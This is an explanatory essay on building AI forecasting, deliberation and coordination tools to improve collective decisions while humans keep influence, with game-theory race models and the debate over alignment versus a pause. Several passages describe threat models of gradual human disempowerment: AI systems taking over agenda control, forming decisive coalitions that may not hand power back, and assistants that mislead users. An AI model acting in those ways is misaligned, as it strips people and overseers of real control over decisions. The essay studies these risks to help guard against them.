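# Using AI to improve collective reasoning and decision-making while humans still hold influence

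## Collective decisions, human influence and the tools in question

Cabinets, parliaments, company boards, summits and electorates make many of the decisions that shape a society. Researchers and companies now build AI systems meant to help such groups decide better. Some forecast events, some guide or summarise discussions, and some help parties negotiate agreements and check that everyone keeps them. Some researchers want people to build and adopt these tools before AI does so much of the work of the economy and the state that human decisions count for less. Their proposal draws on forecasting research, deliberative democracy and game theory, and on a newer argument that people could lose influence over their institutions without any AI system seizing power.

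### A decision that several parties must take together

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) described companies that increasingly saw a case for slowing down, but none that could risk doing so alone. In September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the United States and China to coordinate a slowdown. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported that both governments rejected the idea. President Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, wins!", a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the American debate "fear-mongering", and a professor in Hong Kong saw the proposal as an attempt to keep a vanishing market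 lead.

When Trump and Xi Jinping met later that month, they agreed to a smaller arrangement, with a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the arrangement has no means of enforcement or verification and doesn't restrain either country's AI development.

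Suppose a joint slowdown would have been better for both countries. They could still have failed to slow down for several reasons. If officials wrongly believe that a rushed system is less dangerous than it is, or that the rival is moving faster than it is, they will choose badly however well they talk to one another. They may also fail to pool what they know. Companies hold test results on unreleased models, intelligence services hold estimates of foreign progress, and citizens hold views, which nobody may have asked them for, about which risks are worth running. Or both governments may see that a joint slowdown is better than a race, and race anyway because neither can count on the other to slow down.

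*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research institute RAND, models when that last trap arises. In the model, two countries each choose a baseline or accelerated pace without knowing the other's choice. The first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thought on most or all economic and military tasks, receives a payoff A, and the other receives a payoff B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the catastrophes that haste makes more likely.

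A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expected payoff and loses c. With the invented values A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2.

| Choices | Payoffs if c = 1 | Payoffs if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the baseline pace | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| One accelerates alone | 7 for it, 3 for the other | 5 for it, 1 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 and 5 | 3 and 3 |

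If the cost is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does, so both end up with 5 when they could have had 6. If the cost is 3, a country that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to accelerate. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will still do the same, so the two need a way to assure each other that they will hold back. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs both a shared view of the risk and some way to verify restraint.

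In practice, officials have to estimate c, so the failures overlap. Two governments that wrongly think c is low will behave as if they were in the middle column when they are in the right-hand one. The simplified model assumes that both countries have the same information and the same stakes, and that AGI will arrive, so it explains a mechanism but can't show which column the United States and China are in. It does bear on a common retort to the July petition. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, on the company heads who signed: "They could just stop." In the model, their stopping would not remove the danger, because one accelerating party is enough to impose c on both.

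### Three tests, which can pull apart

*Collective decision quality* here means how well a group's decision does on three separate tests.

- **Accuracy of belief.** Did the group have the facts and the odds right?
- **Fit with what members want after reflection.** Would the members still back the decision once they had heard one another's information and reasons?
- **Capture of available joint gains.** Could the parties have reached some other outcome that left all of them better off?

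When a group fails to pool what its members know, its decision can be worse on any of these. This failure matters most for reflective fit, because the knowledge members don't share includes what they want and why.

A group can improve by one measure and get worse by another. Suppose five officials separately estimate the chance that a rival's AI project will pass some dangerous threshold within a year. They answer 20, 50, 60, 70 and 80 per cent, which averages 56. Then they meet, the most senior of them argues persuasively for 20, and everyone adopts that estimate. Nine months later the rival passes the threshold. The officials agreed completely after the meeting, but their estimate was worse, and they might well have thought the meeting went well.

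An expert panel can also forecast correctly and then pick a policy that most citizens would reject even after hearing the case for it. Two companies that fix prices capture a joint gain at their customers' expense, so whether they pass the third test depends on who counts as a party. Evidence that a tool helps a group pass one test is weak evidence that it helps with the other two.

### Human influence and how it could shrink

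Better collective decisions are worth little if they don't affect what happens. *Human influence* is the degree to which what happens in the economy, the state and culture depends on what people choose. It differs from welfare. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that people might remain numerous and prosperous, and keep their formal authority, while losing any real say over where civilisation goes. The paper represents human agency on a scale from 0 to 1 and concedes that a single number doesn't show how influence is distributed among people. This limitation matters because a few hundred people could keep a high degree of influence while everyone else lost theirs.

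*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that human influence will decline. The title refers to people losing influence in small steps, without any takeover, as competing institutions replace them with AI. The paper argues that institutions serve people partly because people deliberately control them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people. Firms and states need human work and cooperation, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this dependence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

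People have influence over firms as workers and as customers. Roughly 60 per cent of US economic output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. These roles are linked, because people earn money to spend when employers need their work, and firms cater to them because they have that money. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, wages stop being people's main source of income, and people lose influence as customers too, unless someone redistributes the proceeds on an unprecedented scale.

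States depend on people in more ways:

- **Taxes.** Most governments live largely off their citizens' work, which gives them a reason to keep citizens productive. Taxes on AI profits would weaken that reason.
- **Force.** Even a dictator needs guards, and guards can refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt. Automated surveillance and weapons do not refuse, and they may let a state stop protests before these exert any pressure.
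- **Consent and discretion.** Officials interpret the law as they apply it, and most people comply without coercion. AI administration reduces the need for both.
- **Votes.** Elections could continue in full while politicians turn to AI systems for advice on what to pass, how to word it and what the existing law means.

Humans could lose influence even if no one wants that to happen and no AI system seeks power. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't, and governments that keep people in every role fear falling behind rivals that have replaced them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that when institutions try to correct one another, they can shift the burden elsewhere. For example, if the state supports people whose work has lost its market value, those people become dependent on a government that no longer needs their taxes. The milder result is relative disempowerment,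 in which living standards rise but people have less and less say. In the extreme case, people can no longer secure even basic needs.

The nearest thing to historical evidence is the *rentier state*, which lives off oil or similar income and so depends less on its population. Kulveit and colleagues cite such states as examples of governments becoming more autonomous from their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of a "token tax" on AI, uses the same comparison to argue that legislatures should pass such taxes before governments lose the incentive to do so. It adds that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, where many citizens live comfortably but have little political say, a combination that fits the argument better. Norway fits less well, because it was a settled democracy before it found oil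 and remained one. The comparison therefore supports a claim about incentives, but institutions that are already strong when the money arrives may withstand those incentives.

Critics argue that people will still have room to influence the outcome. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show a society moving towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real societies reinterpret new technologies, organise against them and fight over them, and trends sometimes reverse. This is a good objection to treating the decline in human influence as inevitable, but a weaker one to the claim that incentives favour it. Effective resistance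 is also a collective decision, and can fail in all the ways described above.

Direct evidence so far concerns individuals. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, found that the rate of conversations with the potential to disempower the user was rising over time. Users tended to like these conversations in the moment but to rate them poorly when they appeared to have acted on them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that this could scale up as teams of people and AI assistants outcompete people working alone and carry any distortion of the users' values into economically important work. Nobody has yet measured whether these teams carry such distortions into their work.

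### Measuring the loss

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a RAND report, offers a way to track institutions using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. The basic unit is the *decisive coalition*, a set of members who can settle a matter if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any one member leaves. The report proposes measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who is in them.

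A five-person committee that decides by simple majority shows how the measures work. Any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. Moon and Boudreaux describe three paths by which AI can erode human agency, and each would affect this committee differently.

*Disenfranchisement* removes people from the decision. If automation eliminates two of the five seats, any two of the remaining three people can decide. *AI enfranchisement* gives AI systems decision-making power. If two AI systems take over two seats instead, ten trios can still decide, but only one consists entirely of people. *Agenda control* leaves all five people in their seats and lets an AI system choose which options reach them, so a count of seats and votes would show no change. Boudreaux, interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), calls this the most subtle of the three, because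 people never learn of the options that the system left out.

The model also describes an end state in which one minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A council of people who act only by unanimous vote would also fit that definition, so it matters who belongs to the coalition as well as how many coalitions there are. Boudreaux gives several reasons why people might not recover if AI systems formed that coalition. The systems would have to agree to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decision processes would be costly and complex. Boudreaux also suggests practical warning signs that are simpler than the mathematics: how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks a single system covers. RAND is still developing the "agency audits" that would apply the model, so for now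 the model offers a way to measure human influence but no evidence that it has fallen.

### The tools

*Forecasting tools* estimate how likely events are. An official might ask whether a rival government will approve a very large data centre before July, and the tool would search the news and answer "30 per cent". Forecasting tools and source checkers are both examples of *epistemic tools*, which help people find out what is true or likely.

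Researchers commonly grade such answers with the *Brier score*, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. Suppose a system gives 80 per cent to an event that happens and 30 per cent to one that does not. The squared gaps are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, and the score is their average, 0.065. Answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25, and being certain of the wrong answer every time scores 1. The five officials' average of 56 per cent would have scored about 0.19, and the 20 per cent they agreed on scored 0.64. The score covers only questions that somebody thought to ask and that later get a clear answer.

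*Deliberation tools* help a group exchange reasons and find out what its members want. One such tool might read several hundred residents' comments on a planned data centre, draft a common statement, and revise it until people on both sides can accept it. *Coordination tools* help parties find, make and keep agreements. If two governments agreed to limit the size of AI training runs, software in each country's data centres could report whether a run had exceeded the limit and reveal nothing else.

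Each family of tools is designed mainly to meet one of the three tests, but each also gives an AI system some influence over the decision. A tool that drafts the statement residents vote on has a form of agenda control, even if the draft is fair.

The central question is whether building and adopting these tools early, while human influence is still substantial, would improve collective decisions enough to change how people handle more powerful AI. Supporters think it would, and want to speed up these applications relative to dangerous capabilities. Some sceptics think the market will supply the tools anyway, so special effort would add little. Others think governments and firms already understand their situation well enough, but their incentives stop them from acting on it. Still others expect the tools to work, but mainly to benefit whoever controls them.

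## The case for building the tools early

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) sets out the case for speeding these tools up. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might get through the arrival of advanced AI. Their concern is existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Combined with an earlier Forethought essay by Lukas Finnveden, their argument has five premises:

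1. Much catastrophic risk comes from mistakes that very few people want anyone to make.
2. Better foresight and coordination would prevent some of these mistakes.
3. People can speed up the particular AI applications that would help.
4. Even a short speed-up matters if a protective capability then arrives before the danger it answers.
5. One organisation can do this without anyone else's consent.

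### Mistakes that few people want

Finnveden's essay, Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), calls these mistakes "unforced errors". Almost nobody with power wants AI systems to take over or humanity to die out. If either happens, Finnveden thinks, the likeliest reason is that people underestimated the risk. Finnveden's own estimate of the chance of an AI takeover would more than halve if people were going to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. (Beliefs are well calibrated if, for example, the things people call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time.)

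Finnveden expects that a state which saw a significant risk of takeover would stop its own companies from racing. Countries might still race each other knowing the risk, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but Finnveden is fairly optimistic that they would find a way to stop if everyone involved put the risk at 20 per cent or more. In RAND's model of the race, such a belief would raise the estimated harm from moving quickly, though each country would still need some assurance that its rival would hold back.

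*Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (2025), from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, takes a similar view of harmful decisions in general. It argues that most of them happen because people misread a situation, fail to foresee the consequences or miss a solution that would be better for everyone. It cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that leaders often go to war when a settlement would leave both sides better off, because they struggle to share information or make reliable commitments. On this view, a "mistake" includes an outcome that everyone regrets even though each party acted sensibly. This broader definition makes the premise easier to accept, but it also means that better information alone won't prevent all the mistakes.

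Finnveden's estimate is a personal judgement that no experiment can check, but researchers can test the narrower question of whether better information changes officials' decisions.

### What the tools might prevent

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want tools for each stage of handling a danger. Epistemic tools would help people foresee it, and coordination tools would help them agree on a response. "Risk-targeted" applications, such as automated safety research and monitoring for new pathogens, would help them carry it out.

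In a podcast interview about the essay, Vaintrob used the Covid pandemic as an example of poor foresight. Policymakers were slow to treat ventilation as important, and some schools kept their windows closed. A good AI adviser could have pointed out early that ventilation mattered. Vaintrob thinks even advisers with a partisan slant would have helped, because no party gains when its own constituents die.

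Her example for coordination is negotiating a bill in Congress. Each new proposal takes so much research and discussion that negotiators can consider only a few. If every party had an AI delegate that knew its preferences, the delegates could try a huge number of versions and bring back one for the human representatives to accept or reject.

These are thought experiments, and it is hard to test whether a government would have opened the school windows. It is easier to test whether AI tools forecast well or help people reach better agreements, and researchers can do that without waiting for a catastrophe.

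### Speeding up chosen applications

*Differential acceleration* means speeding up chosen helpful applications relative to dangerous capabilities, instead of slowing everything. It is part of a broader strategy called differential technological development, which tries to make the world safer by changing the order in which technologies arrive. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) classifies AI versions of that strategy by whether they speed up helpful things or slow down risky ones, and by whether they target applications or *paradigms*, the basic ways of building AI. For example, someone who favours AI agents that show their steps in readable text, over agents whose workings are harder to inspect, is trying to speed up a safer paradigm. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt mostly want to speed up applications.

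They accept that companies will build many of these applications anyway, and find it hard to imagine bringing an important one forward by decades. For an obviously profitable product, special effort might gain weeks or a few months. For one that is hard to envision or has few paying customers, they think it might gain many months or even years. 80,000 Hours illustrates the difference with forecasting. Traders will pay for predictions about markets, but there is much less commercial demand for good predictions about other things.

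Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe four levers, which a tool for negotiators can illustrate.

- **Data and evaluations.** A developer could collect records of past negotiations, including the working notes that people usually throw away, and write a test that grades the resulting deals. Grading matters because it lets a system learn by trial and error. The Go program AlphaGo could improve by playing against itself because the rules of Go settle who won. A good test also gives other developers a target.
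- **Scaffolding.** This is software around a model that splits a job into steps, fetches information and checks the results. For example, it might have the model list each side's priorities before it drafts anything. Scaffolding can make an existing model much better at a task.
- **Compute allocation.** As AI systems do more of the research, progress on an application depends increasingly on how much computing power somebody gives it. It could therefore be very valuable to persuade an AI company or a government to reserve some for negotiation tools.
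- **Interfaces and trust.** Negotiators may ignore a capable tool because it is awkward to use, because they fear leaks or because they have never heard of its maker. Better design, privacy protection and a trusted brand can remove these obstacles without any advance in AI.

Finnveden also warns that many improvements in AI forecasting or analysis will stop mattering within a couple of years because of the "bitter lesson" that methods that exploit growing computing power tend to overtake methods that rely on human expertise. So Finnveden looks for work that more compute won't make obsolete and that industry doesn't already have strong reasons to do. Scaffolding often fails this test. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would still build it if the temporary boost came at a critical time, or if it produced data that later systems could use.

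Several of Finnveden's own suggestions are better. AI systems could write forecasting questions, wait for the events and look up the answers, which would produce more training data as compute grew. Researchers could also train models only on text from before a certain date and see which methods best predict what happened next. That requires early preparation, because a developer has to commit to training in date order before a large training run begins. Web pages are also surprisingly difficult to date, since publishers revise articles and can add information about later events.

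Some of the most urgent work is experiments with human participants. Finnveden wants to test which arguments, and which kinds of conversation with an AI, lead people towards the truth. A developer can train a model without data from the last three years and then test its forecasts on that period, but this doesn't work with volunteers, who already know what happened. Collecting three years of results on how people forecast with AI help therefore takes three years, so the experiments have to start that long before anyone needs the results.

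In April 2026, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden updated the argument in Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*. They expect that as AI systems take over software development, building the tools will become the easy part, and the scarce inputs will be compute, users' trust and *ground truth*, meaning a way of knowing whether an answer is right. This strengthens the case for collecting human judgements now and weakens the case for hand-writing software that an AI system could soon write cheaply.

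### Why a few months could matter

Suppose governments want to limit how fast AI systems improve their successors, but need a verification tool before they'll sign anything. If AI systems can do most AI research by June and the tool isn't ready until August, the agreement will come too late to govern the first and perhaps most dangerous months. Finishing the tool three months sooner would make it ready in May.

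The same speed-up would achieve much less if the tool were otherwise due a year before or after the danger. Suppose the tool would arrive g months after the danger without special effort, and the effort brings it forward by s months. The effort makes the tool arrive before the danger instead of after it only if g is between 0 and s. Nobody knows g in advance. If it is equally likely to be anywhere from −24 to 24, a three-month speed-up has a 3 in 48 chance of changing which comes first, or about 6 per cent. If faster AI progress compressed the same events into a third of the time, g would fall between −8 and 8, and a three-month speed-up would have a 3 in 16 chance, or about 19 per cent.

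These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think small differences in timing matter most when AI is advancing quickly. However, if faster progress lets anyone build the tool in a week, s shrinks along with g and the advantage disappears. They concede in the appendices that automation and market competition can erase a head start, but think it can still be worth having if it comes at a crucial moment, or if it compounds by making later versions better.

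A verification tool also doesn't count as ready here until the parties use it, so the size of s is an empirical question about adoption as well as engineering.

### Acting without consensus

A group can build a fact-checker on its own, whereas a company that slows down alone may achieve little because its investors and rivals can carry on without it. Forethought's appendices add that trying to delay other people's technology creates opponents, while almost everyone can support useful tools.

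Acting alone works better for some tools than for others. A forecasting system helps its first user, but a treaty verification system does nothing until both governments accept it. People with bad aims can also build tools without permission. A cartel or a group of coup plotters could use coordination tools, so Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026) supports speeding up only carefully chosen versions.

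Some people worry that any investment in AI applications brings dangerous AI closer. According to the appendices, negotiation tools, for instance, are well outside the main line of AI progress. Publicity about them might attract more money to AI, but they would also draw talented people away from other AI work, so the net effect is probably very small. 80,000 Hours is a little warier of forecasting, because the same skill could make AI systems better at planning. It considers fact-checkers much safer to build.

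Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt conclude that "perhaps around 30%" of people in the existential-risk field should make this work a focus now, and that more than half might reasonably do so later. The 30% figure is a judgement rather than a calculation, and it covers risk-targeted applications as well as tools for forecasting and negotiation. 80,000 Hours would like to see perhaps a few hundred more people in the narrower area of decision-making tools. It considers the area immature and can't yet tell which projects would help. Its article draws heavily on Forethought's, so its broad agreement adds little independent support.

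### Early choices that might last

A head start is worth more if early choices shape later ones. Finnveden gives several reasons to think they do.

One reason to build the tools early is that they create feedback loops. People often choose the truth when somebody presents the choice clearly, but people with poor information can't easily tell which methods are reliable. Good tools therefore help their users recognise better tools, while bad tools make it harder for their users to move away from them.

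Finnveden also borrows the philosopher John Rawls's phrase "veil of ignorance", which describes choosing rules before knowing how they will affect you. People who believe they are right expect a good truth-finding method to confirm their views, so they may support it before they know its results. Two rival parties might both welcome an AI system that checks economic claims before it has checked their own. Once it contradicts one party's claims, that party has a reason to oppose it.

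Early investment matters too. Finnveden can imagine AI companies working continuously on forecasting and strategic analysis and sharing the results with other institutions, but can just as easily imagine them putting nearly all their effort into technical research. Finnveden admits that this may only reflect ignorance about which will happen. Who gets the tools first could also have lasting effects. If AI companies, governments and opposition parties gain access at about the same time, they can check one another.

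In a 2026 essay on how AI might change the way people form beliefs, Forethought adds that AI systems learn partly from text that earlier systems wrote, so errors can carry forward. Spreading falsehoods takes effort and institutions adapt to new kinds of deception, which both work against this, but AI reduces that effort and may change faster than institutions can adapt. The essay's historical examples include the Scientific Revolution, when better methods led to still better ones, and cults that cut their members off from doubters. These examples show that self-reinforcing loops occur, but not that a particular AI tool would start one.

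If early tools have lasting effects, it matters a lot which ones come first. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden worry about "trust lock-in", in which a mediocre or slanted tool wins wide trust and then keeps recommending itself. They answer that some tool will have the first-mover advantage regardless, so people who care about accuracy shouldn't leave that position to others.

### Which big change comes first

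*The first type of transformative AI?* (Cotton-Barratt, Vaintrob and Oly Sourbut, Forethought, December 2025) gives a further reason to start early. It argues that early changes from AI will alter who has power, what people believe and what tools they have when later challenges arrive.

On the *silent intelligence explosion* path, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets AI systems improve AI very quickly. AGI then arrives in a world much like today's, with largely the same institutions. People who expect this path should prepare to automate safety research and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown. They can leave most other problems until superintelligent AI can help.

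On the *turbocharged economy* path, AI agents drive rapid growth and speed up research in many fields before AGI arrives. Society gets some practice handling agents of roughly human ability. But many people lose their jobs, governments struggle to keep up, and power may have shifted to different groups by the time AGI arrives. Useful preparation includes legal and technical rules for AI agents and ways to keep power balanced among people.

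On the *epistemics first* path, AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate before highly autonomous agents arrive. People with good systems then understand their situation better than anyone can today, and very large groups may be able to deliberate together. That would make ambitious coordination plans more realistic. But many people could come to rely on assistants that mislead them, so the tools need safeguards from the start.

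Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think people can influence which path the world takes. They regard the silent path as unusually dangerous, and would speed up tools for reasoning and coordination partly to get off it. They also think people today have an advantage in working on early changes, because these are easier to predict and nobody can go back later to shape them. Later problems will probably attract more people, and AI systems will be able to do much of the work.

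One objection is that AGI matters most, so everyone should prepare for it directly. The best argument for this is that AGI may arrive before other AI technologies can spread, and that few people will be preparing for such a sudden change, so each person's contribution would count for more. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that current systems already seem close to what some of these other changes require, that technology rarely advances in one large jump, and that people are often poorly placed to help if AGI does arrive that suddenly. They are more confident that the order of these changes matters than they are in their guess at the order. Much depends on how long AGI takes to arrive and how quickly institutions adopt new tools before then.

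### What the tools could look like

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) introduces a series meant to help people picture the tools and start building them. The sketches fall into five families.

| Family | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Collective epistemics | Make it easier to know what to trust, and reward honesty | Context notes across the web, warnings about misleading rhetoric, reliability tracking, tracing claims to their origin |
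| "Angels-on-the-shoulder" | Help individuals make decisions they will still endorse later | Briefings before a decision, a coach for reflection, warnings before a likely regret |
| Strategic awareness | Show what is happening and what might happen next | Forecasts on demand, automated scenario planning, analysis of public information |
| Coordination | Help groups find common ground and make deals | Fast facilitation, automated negotiation, introductions between people who could work together |
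| Assurance and privacy | Let parties trust an agreement without revealing secrets | Cheap arbitration, confidential monitoring, limited disclosure that lets citizens oversee institutions |

*Reliability tracking* would show how often a public figure's past statements turned out to be right. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) notes that pundits and chief executives can make bold predictions and be wrong without facing consequences. The tool would gather a person's public statements, pick out specific claims with their dates, and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would then check the factual claims against primary sources, the predictions against what happened, and whether the person kept the promises on time. Readers could inspect the method and would see a separate rating for each type of claim, which might show that someone is reliable about chip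 prices but overpromises on release dates.

Vague claims are harder to score, so the sketch suggests taking a weighted average over their plausible meanings. Suppose an executive says that a new model will "transform medicine within two years". The tool might give a weight of 0.5 to the reading that most large hospitals will use it, 0.3 to the reading that patients will live measurably longer, and 0.2 to the reading that regulators will approve a drug it designed. If only the first comes true, the claim scores 0.5. The executive would probably choose different weights, so readers need to be able to see the ones the tool used.

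People could also protect their ratings by saying only dull, safe things or by deleting old mistakes, so the proposed tool would track who makes interesting claims and who deletes posts. For disputed subjects, it could let readers choose which sources to trust. That may make the tool more acceptable, but two readers could then see opposite ratings for the same politician, which would defeat part of the tool's purpose.

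Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and several hundred dollars, depending on the number of claims and how thoroughly each is checked. It thinks the technology is more or less feasible already, and expects bigger problems from lawsuits, public indifference, and unreliable people who attack the tool or set up rivals to it. It suggests starting with users who have a pressing need, such as financial firms that trade on company statements.

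*Ambient superforecasting* would make a good forecast as easy to get as a web search. Superforecasters are people who consistently rank among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. In an example from Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), a user asks, "How good will UK AI be in 2 years?" No event could settle that question, so the tool would first turn it into several that have clear answers, such as whether a British company will have a model in the top ten of a named ranking on a given date. For each question, the tool would look up how often similar things have happened, search for current information and estimate a probability. It would then explain the results, including how they might differ from what the user wanted to know, and warn the user about subjects where its record is weak.

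The first step, choosing the questions, gives the tool a good deal of influence. A question about rankings could make British AI look weak, while one about how many hospitals use it could make it look strong, even if both forecasts were accurate. In the sketch, users could help choose the questions.

Forecasting systems can learn from their results, because it eventually becomes clear which predictions were right. Finnveden expects there to be less data to learn from as forecasts reach further ahead. For events a day or so away, AI systems could generate enough questions and answers to train on directly. For events one to twelve months away, researchers could still learn which styles of reasoning do best. Beyond a year or so, there would be too few outcomes to learn from, and forecasters would have to rely on methods that had worked over shorter periods.

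Forethought rates current systems as comparable to strong human forecasters, a claim that researchers can check in forecasting tournaments. It also concedes that past frequencies help least with some of the most important questions. The first treaty to limit AI training would be one example, since there are no earlier such treaties to count.

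## The case for doubting or opposing the effort

Supporters of building these tools early assume that there will be time to use them, that clearer judgement would change what governments and companies do, that more than a few people would benefit, and that waiting would have serious downsides. Critics dispute each assumption, but they also disagree with one another. Some want to halt AI development, while others think such drastic measures would do harm.

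### Work on alignment or a slowdown instead

Some people who work on *alignment* (making AI systems pursue the aims people want them to pursue) expect very capable AI to arrive abruptly, before weaker systems have changed much else. The main reason is that systems able to do AI research would build better successors, which would build the next ones faster still. MIRI, a research institute that opposes building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), argues that this would happen because computers already write much faster than people and can hold far more in memory, and because developers can redesign an AI system quickly, even after releasing it.

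If that took only months, no ministry would have time to reorganise itself around better forecasts. A commenter on Michael Dickens's essay *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2025) concludes that people should work on alignment, because an aligned superintelligence will probably solve their other problems, and if alignment fails, nothing else they have done will help. On this view, tools for forecasting and negotiation make little difference in either case. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more guarded in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, granting that solving alignment might not be enough on its own, especially under heavy competition. But Carlsmith thinks it would give people safe, superintelligent help with whatever problems remained.

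Dickens would rather pause AI development. Even with aligned AI, people would still face what the essay calls "post-alignment problems", such as misuse, permanent mass unemployment, gradual disempowerment and the welfare of AI systems. Failing at any one of them could be catastrophic, and most research addresses only one. If there were five such problems, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of being solved in time, the chance of solving all five would be about 3 per cent. Dickens expects worse odds, because people have made very little progress on comparable philosophical problems in 300 years.

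Dickens also considers a plan close to the supporters' own, in which people build human-level AI assistants and use them to solve these problems before superintelligence arrives. Dickens objects that nobody knows how to train an AI to do excellent philosophy, because nobody can reliably grade it. Experts can tell Kant from an undergraduate, but they may not be able to say whether Kant was better than Hume. AI will therefore become good at AI research before it becomes good at philosophy, and the intelligence explosion will come first unless people stop it. Dickens doubts that a pause is achievable, or that people would use the time well, but doubts the alternatives more.

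Supporters reply that the abrupt scenario is only one possibility, and that progress so far has been more continuous. *6/4*, a June 2026 newsletter post on AI that improves itself, describes models that within a year went from being slightly helpful with programming to completing hours-long tasks alone. Software work has therefore changed a good deal before superintelligence. But the post also reports early signs of self-improvement, so slower-moving institutions could still have little time. Forethought adds that people can adopt a technology very quickly once it's good enough, even if they ignored it before.

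The commenter's argument also leaves out the case where a superintelligence obeys its owners perfectly, and so solves only the problems they ask it to solve. As someone points out in a reply in the same discussion, "alignment" can mean that an AI system works out what is ethical and does it, or merely that it does what people want. Almost everyone in the field works on the second. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also argues that rapid AI progress would force people to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, on matters such as new weapons and claims to resources in space, and that they can't always leave these decisions to later AI systems.

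Both sides also claim that their own work has more leverage. Lizka Vaintrob worries in a forum post that plans that assume AGI will arrive in a world like today's could turn out almost worthless. For example, earlier AI might have already created enormous political will to act, and nobody would have prepared to use it.

This objection applies more to some tools than to others. A public record of pundits' reliability might need years to gain users, and an abrupt arrival of advanced AI wouldn't allow that. But Dickens thinks that anyone who expects to pause later should lay the groundwork now. A pause between rival countries would need some way to check that both had stopped, so the two camps could at least work together on verification tools.

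### Better forecasts may not stop a race

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that AI capable of building its own successors might make it more likely that people lose control. Anthropic also wrote that an effective slowdown, if one were possible, would probably be good, and according to *6/4*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said something similar. Both companies have kept building more capable models, even though their leaders already appear to understand, without better forecasts, that haste is dangerous.

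Other critics see the same gap between knowing and acting. Dickens observes that nearly all moral philosophers think factory farming is wrong, yet it persists. Another commenter on the essay notes that at least six companies and a dozen governments could each afford to hire 10,000 philosophers and social scientists to work on the problems AI will bring, and none has done so.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is still agree on some measures, including transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan had yet to see concrete US federal action even on these. They blame decades of accumulated procedure and opportunities to block decisions.

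A prisoner's dilemma like the one in RAND's model shows how two countries, A and B, can keep racing even with perfect knowledge. Each decides whether to pause or race. The payoffs are invented, and each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

Suppose both governments have a perfect forecaster, so each knows every number in the table and what the other will do. Each still does better by racing, which gets it 10 instead of 8 if the other pauses and 4 instead of 2 if the other races. So both race and get 4 each, although both foresaw this and would have preferred the 8 each they would get if both paused.

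**Verifiable commitment** can change this. Suppose each country promises to pause for as long as the other does, and inspectors catch secret racing with probability *d*, early enough for the other country to start racing too. A country that cheats gets 4 if it is caught and 10 if it isn't, so cheating is worth 4*d* + 10(1 − *d*) = 10 − 6*d* on average. Keeping the promise is worth 8, so it is the better choice when *d* is above one third.

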